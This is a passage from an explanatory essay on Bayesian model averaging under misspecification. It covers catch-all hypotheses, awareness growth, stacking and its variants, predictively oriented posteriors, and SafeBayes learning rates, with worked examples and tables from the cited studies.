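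Stanford's argument, though, is more about whether a theory is true than about how well it predicts. Astronomers can be sure that Newton's mechanics is not exactly right and still use it to predict eclipses.

Many philosophers conclude that no sensible probability exists for what is not listed, but De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that the book is something else, without being able to say what. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can be confident that the current ones will fail. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A layperson who knows two physics theories only by name has no better grasp of what they imply than of what "neither" implies.

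These examples make a good case that the catch-all's prior need not be arbitrary, but they are less helpful for setting its likelihood. Knowing a friend's taste in books is direct evidence about whether the gift is unusual, whereas a physicist cannot infer from the failure of past theories what reading an unknown theory would predict on a particular instrument. In practice people often reserve a round number for the catch-all, as Ajeya Cotra did with 10% in a forecast of AI timelines.

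### Leaving the number blank

A is ten times as probable as B in every row of the table, because the catch-all's prior and likelihood cancel when A's probability is divided by B's. The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, suggested giving it no numerical probability and calculating probabilities only among the hypotheses that people had seriously proposed.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, developed this idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their "vocal" version, the catch-all has an unspecified prior τ and an unspecified likelihood x. If hypothesis i has the prior pᵢ among the listed hypotheses and the likelihood Lᵢ, its posterior probability is

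$$P(H_i \mid \text{data}) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,p_i L_i}{(1-\tau)\sum_j p_j L_j + \tau x}.$$

Nobody can evaluate this expression, but the ratio of any two such posteriors is an ordinary number. The "silent" version leaves out τ and x and conditions every probability on the truth being on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for everyday use and the vocal one when somebody proposes a new hypothesis.

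Leaving τ blank also addresses a worry raised by the philosopher John Earman, who described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 0.10 and each new theory is given half of what remains, the tenth receives about 0.0001, however good it is. If the total is not fixed, the reserve cannot run out. Sprenger feared that an honestly set catch-all would take almost all the probability and make the candidates indistinguishable. In the vocal version, the ratios between candidates stay the same even if τ is close to one.

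The drawback is that every probability becomes conditional, which Wenmackers and Romeijn accept. Dennis Lindley had accepted it in the 1962 discussion, where he said that a posterior probability of one third meant he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that Lindley could do so only if he knew that the condition was true. He added that two such probabilities may not be comparable. If one analyst gives a penny a one-third chance of being fair after considering one set of alternatives, and another reaches one third for a different penny with a different set, the same action may not be justified in both cases.

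The open-minded approach is enough for ranking candidates. But a town deciding about a flood wall needs an unconditional chance of flooding, which requires values for τ and for the chance of flooding under the catch-all. Instead of choosing a single value for each, the town could use a set of probabilities.

### When somebody proposes a new hypothesis

Suppose the analyst in the running example sees the 100 observations and then adds a ninth candidate with mean 3.5 and the same prior as each of the others. The data favour it over N(3,1) by 7.5 nats, or about 1,800 to 1. The weight of N(3,1) falls from 99.995% to 0.06%, with no new data. Yet N(3,1) is still about 22,000 times as probable as the candidate with mean 4.

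The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, made this stability into a general rule. When people become aware of new possibilities, probability moves to them proportionally from the old ones, so that for any two old possibilities A and B

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}.$$

If A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, and a new possibility C receives 0.5, then A drops to 0.3 and B to 0.2. The rule scales the old probabilities down by the same factor, which is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, where possibilities are ruled out and the rest are scaled up. Karni and Vierø derive it from assumptions about choice, roughly that discovering a new possibility should not change a person's preferences between bets that concern only the old ones. The rule does not determine how much probability C should receive.

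In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) showed that the rule can give contradictory instructions. In the paper's example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and assign a probability of 0.5 each to the landlord and Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. You then realise there may be a second tenant. If every old ratio must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the second tenant gets a probability of zero. The sensible response is to lower the probabilities of the landlord and Bob while keeping them equal, which makes "a tenant" more probable than before.

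Restricting the rule to the landlord and Bob would fix this case, but Mahtani's other example rules out that solution. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore assign probability 0.5 to each of "heads", "tails" and "lion". You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5 each, and only the probability of "lion" should fall. The two examples have the same logical structure but require opposite answers, so no rule based only on that structure can handle both. The examples differ in the background knowledge we have about flats and coins.

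Analysts face the same choice when they add a model to a list. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a trend line and a simulation, then hears of a second simulation. If the new simulation is a real rival, like the second tenant, each model might get one third, which raises the simulations' combined weight to two thirds. If it is a minor variant of the first, like the other design for tails, the problem of near-copies arises again, and the trend line should keep its half while the two simulations share the rest.

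Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, raise a different objection, that a new possibility can change what the old evidence means. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. The suggestion should make an affair less probable relative to their just being warm friends, which changes the ratio between two old possibilities. A defender could reply that the rule governs the moment of becoming aware, and that the ratio changes in a separate step of learning afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, since nothing else happens that you could learn from. They conclude that the ratio of two old possibilities should stay the same only when the new one is irrelevant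 to the comparison between them.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but divides them differently. People first revise the set of possibilities they recognise, then extend their beliefs to the revised set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule for the second.

The rule is safer for lists of statistical models than these examples suggest. Each candidate in the running example gives the data a definite probability that does not depend on the rest of the list, so adding a ninth cannot change the likelihood ratios among the other eight. Their priors can still change if the new candidate resembles some of them or gives the analyst a reason to rethink them.

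### Credit for data already seen

A new hypothesis often comes from looking at the data, so it is unclear how much credit it should get for fitting them. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one, but even a careless kitchen would produce this result only once in 3,125 times. The inspector then thinks of a third explanation, that the test strips were contaminated and would always show positive. If she gives it the same prior as the others, it becomes 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen. She reaches this conclusion without testing any more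 dishes, and it seems reasonable.

The same reasoning can favor hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose that after 20 tosses of a fair coin, someone proposes that the coin was bound to land as it did and will land heads from now on. This hypothesis gives the 20 results a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them a probability of about one in a million. Even if the tailored hypothesis had a thousandth of the fair-coin hypothesis's prior, it ends up about 1,000 times as probable. The next tail refutes it, but someone can then propose another that fits all the tosses so far. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, because false hypotheses can keep being added in this way, none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees that beliefs converge on the truth, even when the true hypothesis is on the list.

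Their repair limits the priors of new hypotheses and treats each one as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the analyst's own forecasts did. Only later data can then raise or lower its weight. This restores a form of the guarantee, but it would also stop the inspector from counting the five positive tests as evidence that the strips are contaminated. She would have to try the strips on a dish she knew to be clean.

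## Stacking: weights chosen by predictive performance

Stacking weights the candidates so that their blend predicts as well as possible, whether or not any of them is true. The analyst scores blends on observations that were not used to fit the candidates and keeps the weights of the highest-scoring blend. David Wolpert introduced the method in 1992 for single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to forecasts that are probability distributions.

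### The procedure

The analyst removes one observation, fits every candidate to the rest, and records the probability density that each fitted candidate gives to the missing observation. Doing this for each of the n observations in turn yields a table with n rows and one column per candidate. The stacking weights are the solution to

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k), \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1,$$

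where y₋ᵢ stands for the data without observation i. The analyst then refits every candidate to all the data and averages their forecasts with these weights. The total score is a concave function of the weights, so it has no false peaks and ordinary optimisation software can find the maximum.

Holding observations out matters because a model usually fits data it has already seen better than it predicts new data. Suppose the data are 2.2, 3.1, 3.6 and 4.7, and one model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean with a flat prior. When the model is fitted to all four values, it centres its forecast on 3.4 and gets a log score of −1.71 for the value 4.7. When it is fitted to only the other three, it centres its forecast on 2.97 and scores −2.19. If models were scored on data they had already seen, the most flexible ones would tend to get too much weight.

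The eight candidates in the running example have no parameters to fit, so their held-out densities are the same as their ordinary densities. The table shows the two candidates that matter for these four observations and the best blend.

| Observation | N(3,1) | N(4,1) | 0.64 of N(3,1) and 0.36 of N(4,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.213 |
| 3.1 | 0.397 | 0.266 | 0.350 |
| 3.6 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.346 |
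| 4.7 | 0.094 | 0.312 | 0.173 |
| Total log score | −5.63 | −6.03 | −5.41 |

The blend is never the best forecast for an observation, but it avoids the worst errors of both candidates. The other six candidates get zero weight.

BMA gives weights similar to stacking's here, 0.59 to mean 3 and 0.39 to mean 4, but the two methods' weights diverge as more data arrive. Suppose each of the four values appears 25 times, for a total of 100 observations. BMA then gives mean 3 a weight of 0.99995. The stacking weights stay at 0.64 and 0.36, because repeating the data multiplies every blend's total score by 25 and the same blend still scores best.

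Stacking's weights don't concentrate because it scores the blend as a whole, whereas BMA scores the candidates one at a time. Using held-out scores is not enough to prevent concentration. Yao and colleagues also tested "pseudo-BMA", which still scores candidates separately but makes each one's weight proportional to the exponential of its total held-out log score. In the running example, those weights are identical to BMA's, so they concentrate just as fast.

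### The best blend in the running example

With unlimited data from the true distribution, stacking gives a weight of about 0.62 to mean 3, 0.38 to mean 4 and zero to the rest. These weights are close to the earlier blend of 0.6 and 0.4, which cut the loss from 0.08 nats to about 0.01. They reduce the loss by only another 0.0001 nats.

The blend still has the wrong variance, about 1.24 instead of 1, which is why it overstated the chance of a flood in the river wall example. Its weights also aren't probabilities of being right, since mean 4 keeps a weight of 0.38 even when the data leave no doubt that mean 3 is nearer the truth.

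The estimated weights are noisy because the score is flat around its peak. If the analyst divides the weight only between means 3 and 4, the weight on mean 3 has a standard deviation of about 0.12 with 100 observations. This noise adds only about 0.005 nats to the expected loss, so the forecast is much more reliable than the weights. A weight of 0.7 should therefore not be read as a measure of how good a model is.

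The analyst can replace the log score with another score, but some choices work badly. The original form of stacking minimises the squared error of the average prediction, so in the running example all weights that give the blend the right mean do equally well. A weight of 0.66 on the candidate with mean 1 and 0.34 on the candidate with mean 8 gives a mean of 3.4 and a variance of about 12. Yao and colleagues found that stacking by squared error produced oddly broad forecasts of this kind, though its point predictions were good.

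### Avoiding thousands of refits

Eight models and 1,000 observations would require 8,000 fits. Yao and colleagues avoid most of them by using the draws that Bayesian software produces when it fits a model once to all the data. The posterior without observation i is proportional to the full posterior divided by p(yᵢ | θ), so the analyst can reweight S draws θ¹ to θˢ to imitate a fit that never saw yᵢ:

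$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)\;\approx\;\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta^{s},M_k)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Dividing by the probability of yᵢ gives an enormous weight to any draw that makes yᵢ very improbable, so a handful of such draws can determine the answer. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling addresses this by fitting a standard curve for heavy tails to the largest 20% of the weights and replacing those weights with values from the curve.

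One parameter of the fitted curve measures how heavy the tail is, and the approximation is unreliable when this parameter exceeds 0.7. This happens when the model would look quite different without a particular observation. In such cases, Yao and colleagues refit the model without that observation. They also found that leave-one-out scores were a poor guide to performance on new data when there were fewer than about five observations per model parameter.

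### Simulations

Yao and colleagues ran the example of eight normal distributions on 500 simulated datasets. On average, stacking had a better log score than BMA except when the samples were extremely small. They then fixed the sample size at 15 and added more and more copies of N(4,1) to the list. The copies made BMA's forecast worse but left stacking's unchanged, because they don't make any new blends possible.

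Yao and colleagues' next simulation was closer to ordinary practice. The outcome depended weakly on 15 variables, and each of the 15 candidates was a regression on only one of them. They compared seven ways of choosing or combining the candidates, using samples of 5 to 200 observations and 100 repetitions. Stacking appeared to do best even in small samples. BMA beat the methods that select a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the sample grew and it concentrated its weight on one regression.

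In a second version, the first candidate used one variable, the second used two, and so on. The last used all 15 and was the true model. With large samples, stacking found the true model but BMA did not, because the vague priors on the coefficients penalised the larger models. Stacking was unstable in the smallest samples.

They also compared stacking with a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the candidates' parameters together. This resembles Minka's remedy of adding blends to the list of candidates. When the candidates have no parameters, the two approaches nearly coincide. But with three one-variable regressions and 4 to 50 observations, the mixture model had too many quantities to estimate at once. It predicted worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long to run.

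Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, asked when BMA is a better choice than stacking. In one example, each of the three candidates was a regression on three variables, and no variable appeared in more than one candidate. Clarke generated samples of 100 observations from four true models and measured the expected squared error of the averaged coefficients.

| Variables in the true model | Relation to the list | BMA | Stacking |
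|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Identical to the first candidate | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | Draws on all three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | Draws on two candidates and adds a variable that none has | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | Draws on one candidate and adds two variables that none has | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Stacking has the lower error when the truth combines parts of several candidates. BMA does better when the truth is on the list, and narrowly in the last row, where only one candidate has anything to contribute. Clarke attributes that last result to the two missing variables, which act like extra noise that no weighting of the candidates can remove. Across a wider set of examples, Clarke found that BMA did better when the truth was close to the list and stacking usually did better when it was not. An analyst who doubts the list risks little by stacking, since it lowers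 the error by 20% and 32% in the second and third rows, while BMA's advantage in the first is 0.013.

### What the proofs guarantee

The held-out score is useful only if it predicts the score on future data. Le and Clarke prove that, in M-complete problems, the difference between the average held-out loss and the expected loss on the next observation shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This holds for squared error, absolute error and the log score. The stacking weights therefore approach the weights that a Bayesian would choose to minimise expected loss. Stacking has no formal justification in M-open problems as Le and Clarke define them, although people use it there.

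Le and Clarke calculate the expected loss from the analyst's own posterior beliefs, which may be mistaken. Zulj and colleagues instead ask how the weights perform under the process that actually generates the data. They prove what statisticians call an oracle property. If L(w) is the loss with weights w and ŵ are the stacking weights, then

$$\frac{L(\hat w)}{\min_{w} L(w)}\;\longrightarrow\;1$$

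as the sample grows. In the limit, the analyst does as well as someone who knew the best weights all along, and therefore at least as well as the best single candidate. Their proof is for linear regressions with normal priors, and they argue that existing results extend it to logistic regression. It concerns average predictions, so it does not cover whole distributions.

Both guarantees are relative to the list. With a true mean of 40, stacking would settle on mean 8 just as BMA does.

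The requirement that the weights sum to one can also be too strict for point predictions. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated and equally important effects, and each of two candidates captures one of them. Stacking gives each candidate a weight of 1/2, so the combined prediction is half as large as it should be. Le and Clarke drop the requirement for this reason. Probability forecasts must keep the requirement, because otherwise the blend would not be a probability distribution. In that case, it is better to build a regression that contains both effects.

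### Weights that change from case to case

A single set of weights loses accuracy when different candidates predict better for different inputs. In *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) give an example in which an input x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance of an event is exactly x. One candidate always gives a chance of 0.5, and the other gives √x. The second has the better average log score, −0.58 against −0.69. But the first is better when x is between 0.25 and 0.67, so a forecaster who can see x should vary the weights with it.

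According to the same paper, each ordinary stacking weight is approximately the share of cases in which that candidate gives the outcome a higher probability than any other candidate does. This approximation holds only if the best candidate in each case almost always beats the others by a wide margin. It fails in the running example, where the candidates overlap heavily. N(3,1) gives the highest density to the roughly 36% of observations between 2.5 and 3.5, but its weight is 0.62.

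Stacking separately within each group of cases lets the weights vary, but gives erratic results in small groups. Hierarchical stacking uses a prior that pulls each group's weights towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has few observations. Yao and colleagues tested this on a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells, using five regressions to predict which households would switch to a neighbour's well. One regression fitted badly at high arsenic levels, and hierarchical stacking reduced its weight there. When the weights could vary without the prior, chance variation among the 7% of respondents with at least a high school education pushed many of the weights almost to zero or one. Over 50 random splits of the data, hierarchical stacking had the best average log score and the best-calibrated probabilities.

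They also combined eight models of opinion polls for the 2016 US presidential election, letting the weights differ between states. Hierarchical stacking again forecast the next week's polls best. Its advantage was largest early in the campaign, when polls were scarce, and shrank as the models' predictions became more similar. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applies the method to astronomy, letting the weights depend on each star's measured features.

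### Small samples

After a single observation of 3.4, stacking puts all its weight on the candidate with mean 3, while BMA still spreads its weight over several candidates. That candidate gives 3.4 the highest density, and the stacking objective has no penalty for extreme weights. Stacking can therefore put too much weight on one candidate when there are few observations, though it improves as data arrive.

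Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, compared stacking with pseudo-BMA-style weights based on cross-validation at different sample sizes. In each of 1,000 simulations, the outcome depended on up to 20 variables, and the ten candidates were regressions on one to five variables picked at random. Stacking predicted substantially worse than the pseudo-BMA-style weights when there were very few observations, but better when there were many.

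Vassend proposes a method that is meant to do well at both ends. It starts from each model's "optimism", the amount by which its log score on the data used to fit it exceeds its score on new data. The analyst estimates optimism by cross-validation and gives each model a starting weight proportional to e^(−optimism), so that models prone to overfitting start lower. The final weights minimise

$$\sum_k w_k\log\frac{w_k}{w_k^{\text{start}}}\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y_i),$$

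where p_k is model k's forecast after fitting to all the data. The first term is the KL divergence from the starting weights, and the second is the blend's loss on the data. The second term grows with the sample while the first does not, so the starting weights matter less and less.

If the list contains only N(3,1) and N(4,1), both have zero optimism and start with a weight of one half. For the four observations in the table above, the method gives N(3,1) a weight of 0.55, while stacking gives it 0.64. With 25 copies of the data, the method gives it 0.63.

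Vassend gives a reason for measuring distance from the starting weights by KL divergence and for using a multiplier of one. If the analyst has to put all the weight on a single model, the method must pick the same one as ordinary selection by fit minus optimism. Within a broad class of distance measures, only this combination does so in every case.

Vassend also combined six machine-learning models on 12 public datasets. The new method had the best log score on nine of them, including one tie. Its average loss was 0.337 nats, compared with 0.341 for stacking. The advantage was clearest on the two smallest datasets, with 65 and 99 observations, where the new method cut the loss from 0.287 to 0.270 and from 0.286 to 0.275. Stacking did slightly better on the two largest. The new method therefore looks most useful with a hundred observations or fewer, and the choice between it and stacking matters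 little for mid-sized datasets.

### Stacking models written by a language model

Lists of candidates used to be short because people had to write each model. In Large Language Bayes, the user instead describes a problem in words, and a language model writes many small statistical programs that might fit it. The original version combines these programs by BMA. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) replaced BMA with stacking, arguing that we shouldn't expect such a list to contain the true model.

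They tested it by predicting US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each hazard, a language model wrote 250 programs. They discarded duplicates and programs that did not run, fitted the rest to 20 counties, and scored the forecasts on 10 others.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Held-out score, BMA | Held-out score, stacking |
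|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs but did not improve the forecasts. Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking represents uncertainty about the models more faithfully without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that the scores do not show that the extra uncertainty is the right amount. In the flood task, the score is the same to three decimal places, so the two programs probably made almost identical predictions, and dividing the weight between them does not reflect real uncertainty.

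The design also gave stacking little chance to do better. Twenty counties is not much data for weighting a long list of programs. The programs' leave-one-out densities were too hard to compute, so the researchers used lower bounds, which may be tighter for some programs than for others. They also penalized weights that differed from BMA's. The flood forecasts were very poor whatever the weights. Even spread over all ten counties, a score of −370 corresponds to a typical density of about 10⁻¹⁶ for each outcome. A predictive check would have shown that improving the programs mattered more than improving their weights.

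### From a list of models to a range of parameter values

The difference between scoring candidates and scoring blends also matters inside a single model, where each parameter value is in effect a candidate. Suppose the model is N(θ,1) and the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 2. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior for θ narrows to a point at 3.4. The forecast then has variance 1, half the true variance, and loses 0.15 nats per observation relative to the true distribution. Averaging over θ with a normal distribution of mean 3.4 and variance 1 would instead make the forecast exactly right.

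McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, define a posterior that behaves in this way. Write Π for the prior and Q for a distribution over θ. With the log score and independent observations, the ordinary posterior is the Q that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi),$$

and the predictively oriented posterior is the Q that minimises

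$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi).$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The first averages the losses of the individual parameter values, and the second is the loss of their average forecast. If the true variance were 1 or less, spreading θ out would not improve the forecast, and both posteriors would concentrate at 3.4.

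McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough independent data, the new posterior predicts better than the ordinary one whenever some blend of parameter values predicts better than any single value. When the model is correct, the two posteriors predict almost equally well. The researchers also compared them on data from about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, predicting an object's redshift (the stretching of its light) from its brightness at several wavelengths. The ordinary posterior's intervals were too narrow at levels above 90%, while the new posterior had much better coverage and a better log score.

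A spread that does not shrink can also show where a model fails. In a logistic regression of success on distance, fitted to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, the new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the data may contain two groups of golfers. A curve of the wrong shape might produce the same pattern, so the peaks justify further investigation but do not establish that the groups exist.

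The main drawback is that this posterior is hard to compute. Analysts can update an ordinary posterior with each new observation, but this one has no rule for doing so, and the existing algorithm moves a large set of interacting points that need careful tuning. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) derives an approximation whose density is easy to evaluate, so analysts can use a much wider range of standard sampling software.

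### Outcomes to score, and cases like the future ones

All these methods need a fair number of outcomes to learn from, each definite enough to score, and those outcomes must resemble the cases the analyst wants to predict. Leaving out one observation at a time can violate this second condition without anyone noticing. In a daily series, predicting Wednesday's value from Tuesday's and Thursday's is much easier than predicting tomorrow's, and a candidate that fills gaps well may forecast badly.

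The solution is to make the held-out task resemble the real one. In *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*, Presicce and Banerjee (2026) use a series of satellite maps and score each candidate only on its forecast of the next map from the earlier ones. *Probabilistic Causal Panel Analysis* (2026) applies the same principle to estimates of a policy's effect. When the target is an average effect over several years, the held-out block covers a comparable period.

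The mix of cases may also change. If a hospital chooses weights using mostly young patients and then treats mostly old ones, the weights will favour models that predict well for the young. The hospital can count each old patient more heavily in the score, but the score will be noisy if there are few of them. Weights that vary with age avoid the problem as long as the data include some patients of every relevant age and the link between age and outcome stays the same.

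Stacking requires observed outcomes to score predictions against, and no adjustment to the method can make up for their absence. AI will reach a given level for the first time only once, so forecasters cannot rank their models on a series of such dates. Moral theories cannot be scored either, because no later observation reveals which theory judged a case correctly.

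## Robust Bayes: weakening the update and guarding the decision

Robust Bayesian methods keep a single posterior but rely less on its being right. Some weaken the update, so that each observation shifts the weights less. Others leave the posterior unchanged and look for an action that would still have tolerable results if the truth were some distance from that posterior.

### A regression in which more data makes the model worse

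Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built an example in which ordinary Bayes goes wrong even though one of the candidates is good. In the simplest version, the task is to predict y from a number x between −1 and 1, and the true average of y is zero at every x. The candidates are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50. Each assumes normal noise around the curve, with an unknown variance that is the same at every x.

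A coin toss decides each data point. After heads, x is random and y is pure noise. After tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). About half the points therefore have no noise, so the assumption of constant noise is false. The flat line at zero is still the best candidate, with the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared error. Its noise variance also equals its average squared error.

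With 100 data points, the posterior average is a curve that swings well away from zero, even though the exact points lie on the right line. Ordinary Bayes does very well when it is fitted only to the noisy points.

The main experiments replaced the polynomials with regressions on up to 50 variables, of which only the first four mattered. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables. The squared error of ordinary Bayes was about three times that of the best candidate until about 100 observations, after which ordinary Bayes recovered. Recovery took much more data with 100 variables instead of 50. These results suggest that ordinary Bayes might never recover with infinitely many variables, though Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this. When the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayes did very well with either 50 or 100 variables.

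They acknowledge that they chose the example to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect was smaller but still present when the exact points had a little scatter. One commonly recommended prior avoided the effect until the share of exact points increased.

### Why the log score improves while the predictions get worse

Each candidate curve has the same noise level at every x, but the spread of an average of many curves can vary with x. The complicated curves all pass close to (0, 0), where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere, so their average is a very narrow forecast at x = 0 and a wider one everywhere else. The narrow forecast gets a very high log score for each data point at (0, 0), which can outweigh the average's poor scores at the other points.

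The table shows a simplified case. The noisy points have variance 0.05, so the best single candidate has variance 0.025. The averaged forecast is ten times narrower at zero and misses the true mean by 0.2 elsewhere. Log scores can be positive here because a probability density can exceed one.

| | Best single candidate | Average of many curves |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecast at x = 0 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
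| Variance of the forecast elsewhere | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Error in the mean elsewhere | 0 | 0.2 |
| Log score at the exact points | 0.93 | 2.08 |
| Expected log score at the noisy points | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| Overall log score | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Overall squared error | 0.025 | 0.045 |

The average has the better log score but nearly twice the squared error. Bayes' rule weights each model by how well its averaged forecasts predicted the data in sequence, so models with many variables gain weight from this kind of forecast. In the regression, a log score close to the best implies a squared error close to the best for any single candidate, but not for an average of candidates.

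In this example, BMA outscores the candidate nearest the truth. It can never outscore the candidate that fits best in hindsight, which here has 50 free coefficients, follows the noise and scores higher still. If the model and prior were right, the averaged forecasts would have at most an e^(−K) chance of beating the true parameter values by K nats or more. In one run, they were more than 30 nats ahead of the candidate nearest the truth after about 90 observations, which is strong evidence of misspecification.

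### Adding a learning rate

The proposed repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta)^{\eta}.$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. With η = 0.4, ten observations count as much as four. When a model has unknown parameters, the power applies to the likelihood of each parameter value, before averaging over the prior. Raising the averaged likelihood to a power would give a different answer.

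In the running example, a learning rate η multiplies the log odds between N(3,1) and N(4,1). The same candidate stays ahead, so the worse one, N(4,1), leads as often as before, but with η below 1 it leads by a wide margin less often. Under ordinary Bayes, the share of samples that give N(4,1) more than 99% of the pair's weight peaks at about 9%. With η = 0.4, the peak is under 2%.

The right learning rate η can sometimes be calculated with simple algebra. Suppose the model is N(θ,1) but the data have variance 2. With a flat prior, the posterior variance of θ is 1/(ηn), while the sample average varies around the true mean with variance 2/n. Setting η = 1/2 makes these variances equal. The forecast of the next observation is still too narrow, because the learning rate changes only the uncertainty about θ.

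### Choosing the rate by sequential prediction

Usually nobody knows the right rate. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a grid of values and runs through the data in order for each. Before each observation, it computes the posterior from the earlier ones and then records how badly a parameter value drawn from that posterior would predict the next one, on average. It selects the rate with the smallest total:

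$$\hat\eta=\arg\min_{\eta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\big].$$

SafeBayes takes the logarithm for each parameter value separately and then averages the scores, so a posterior cannot do well by combining bad curves into a good average. Taking the logarithm last would score the averaged forecast instead. In the regression example, this selects a rate close to 1 because the averaged forecast has a misleadingly good score. The total scores from the two methods nearly agree when the posterior is concentrated. A large gap between them shows that the averaged forecast behaves unlike any single candidate.

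With 100 points in the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4, and the fitted curve stayed close to zero. In the main experiments, it needed about twice as many observations as it did with constant noise to reach the same error, which is as good as can be expected when half the points carry almost no information. With constant noise, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when choosing among models of different sizes, but better when the model had all 50 variables and a prior that allowed for much larger effects than the real ones.

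The theory behind SafeBayes is less complete than these results. Grünwald proved earlier that the method finds the best candidate if the ratio between any two candidates' densities has an upper limit, but normal distributions don't meet this condition. The proof also applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, while an analyst would normally use the last one.

SafeBayes concentrates the posterior on good individual candidates instead of relying on blends of them, whereas the predictively oriented posterior favors blends. Grünwald and van Ommen therefore recommend ordinary Bayes to anyone who cares only about the log score, and a lower learning rate to anyone who wants the regression curve itself.

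### Comparing ways of choosing the rate

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests SafeBayes against three other ways of choosing the learning rate. One chooses the rate so that an update yields as much information as it should if the model were right. Another matches the posterior's spread to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. The third, a calibration algorithm, resamples the data many times and adjusts the rate until 95% intervals contain the original estimate in 95% of the resamples.

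The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value in the most severe version of each test with 400 observations. In the first test, the size of the noise depended on one of the predictors. In the second, extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution. The third estimated how much a medical measurement must improve for a patient to have a 50% chance of reporting feeling better, using a model that assumed the wrong curve for that chance.

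| Method | Average rate, uneven noise | Coverage, uneven noise | Coverage, extreme errors | Coverage, wrong curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.53 | 95% | 96% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 96% | 29% |
| Information matching | 0.89 | 81% | 96% | 23% |
| Reweighted data | 1.25 | 69% | 89% | 24% |

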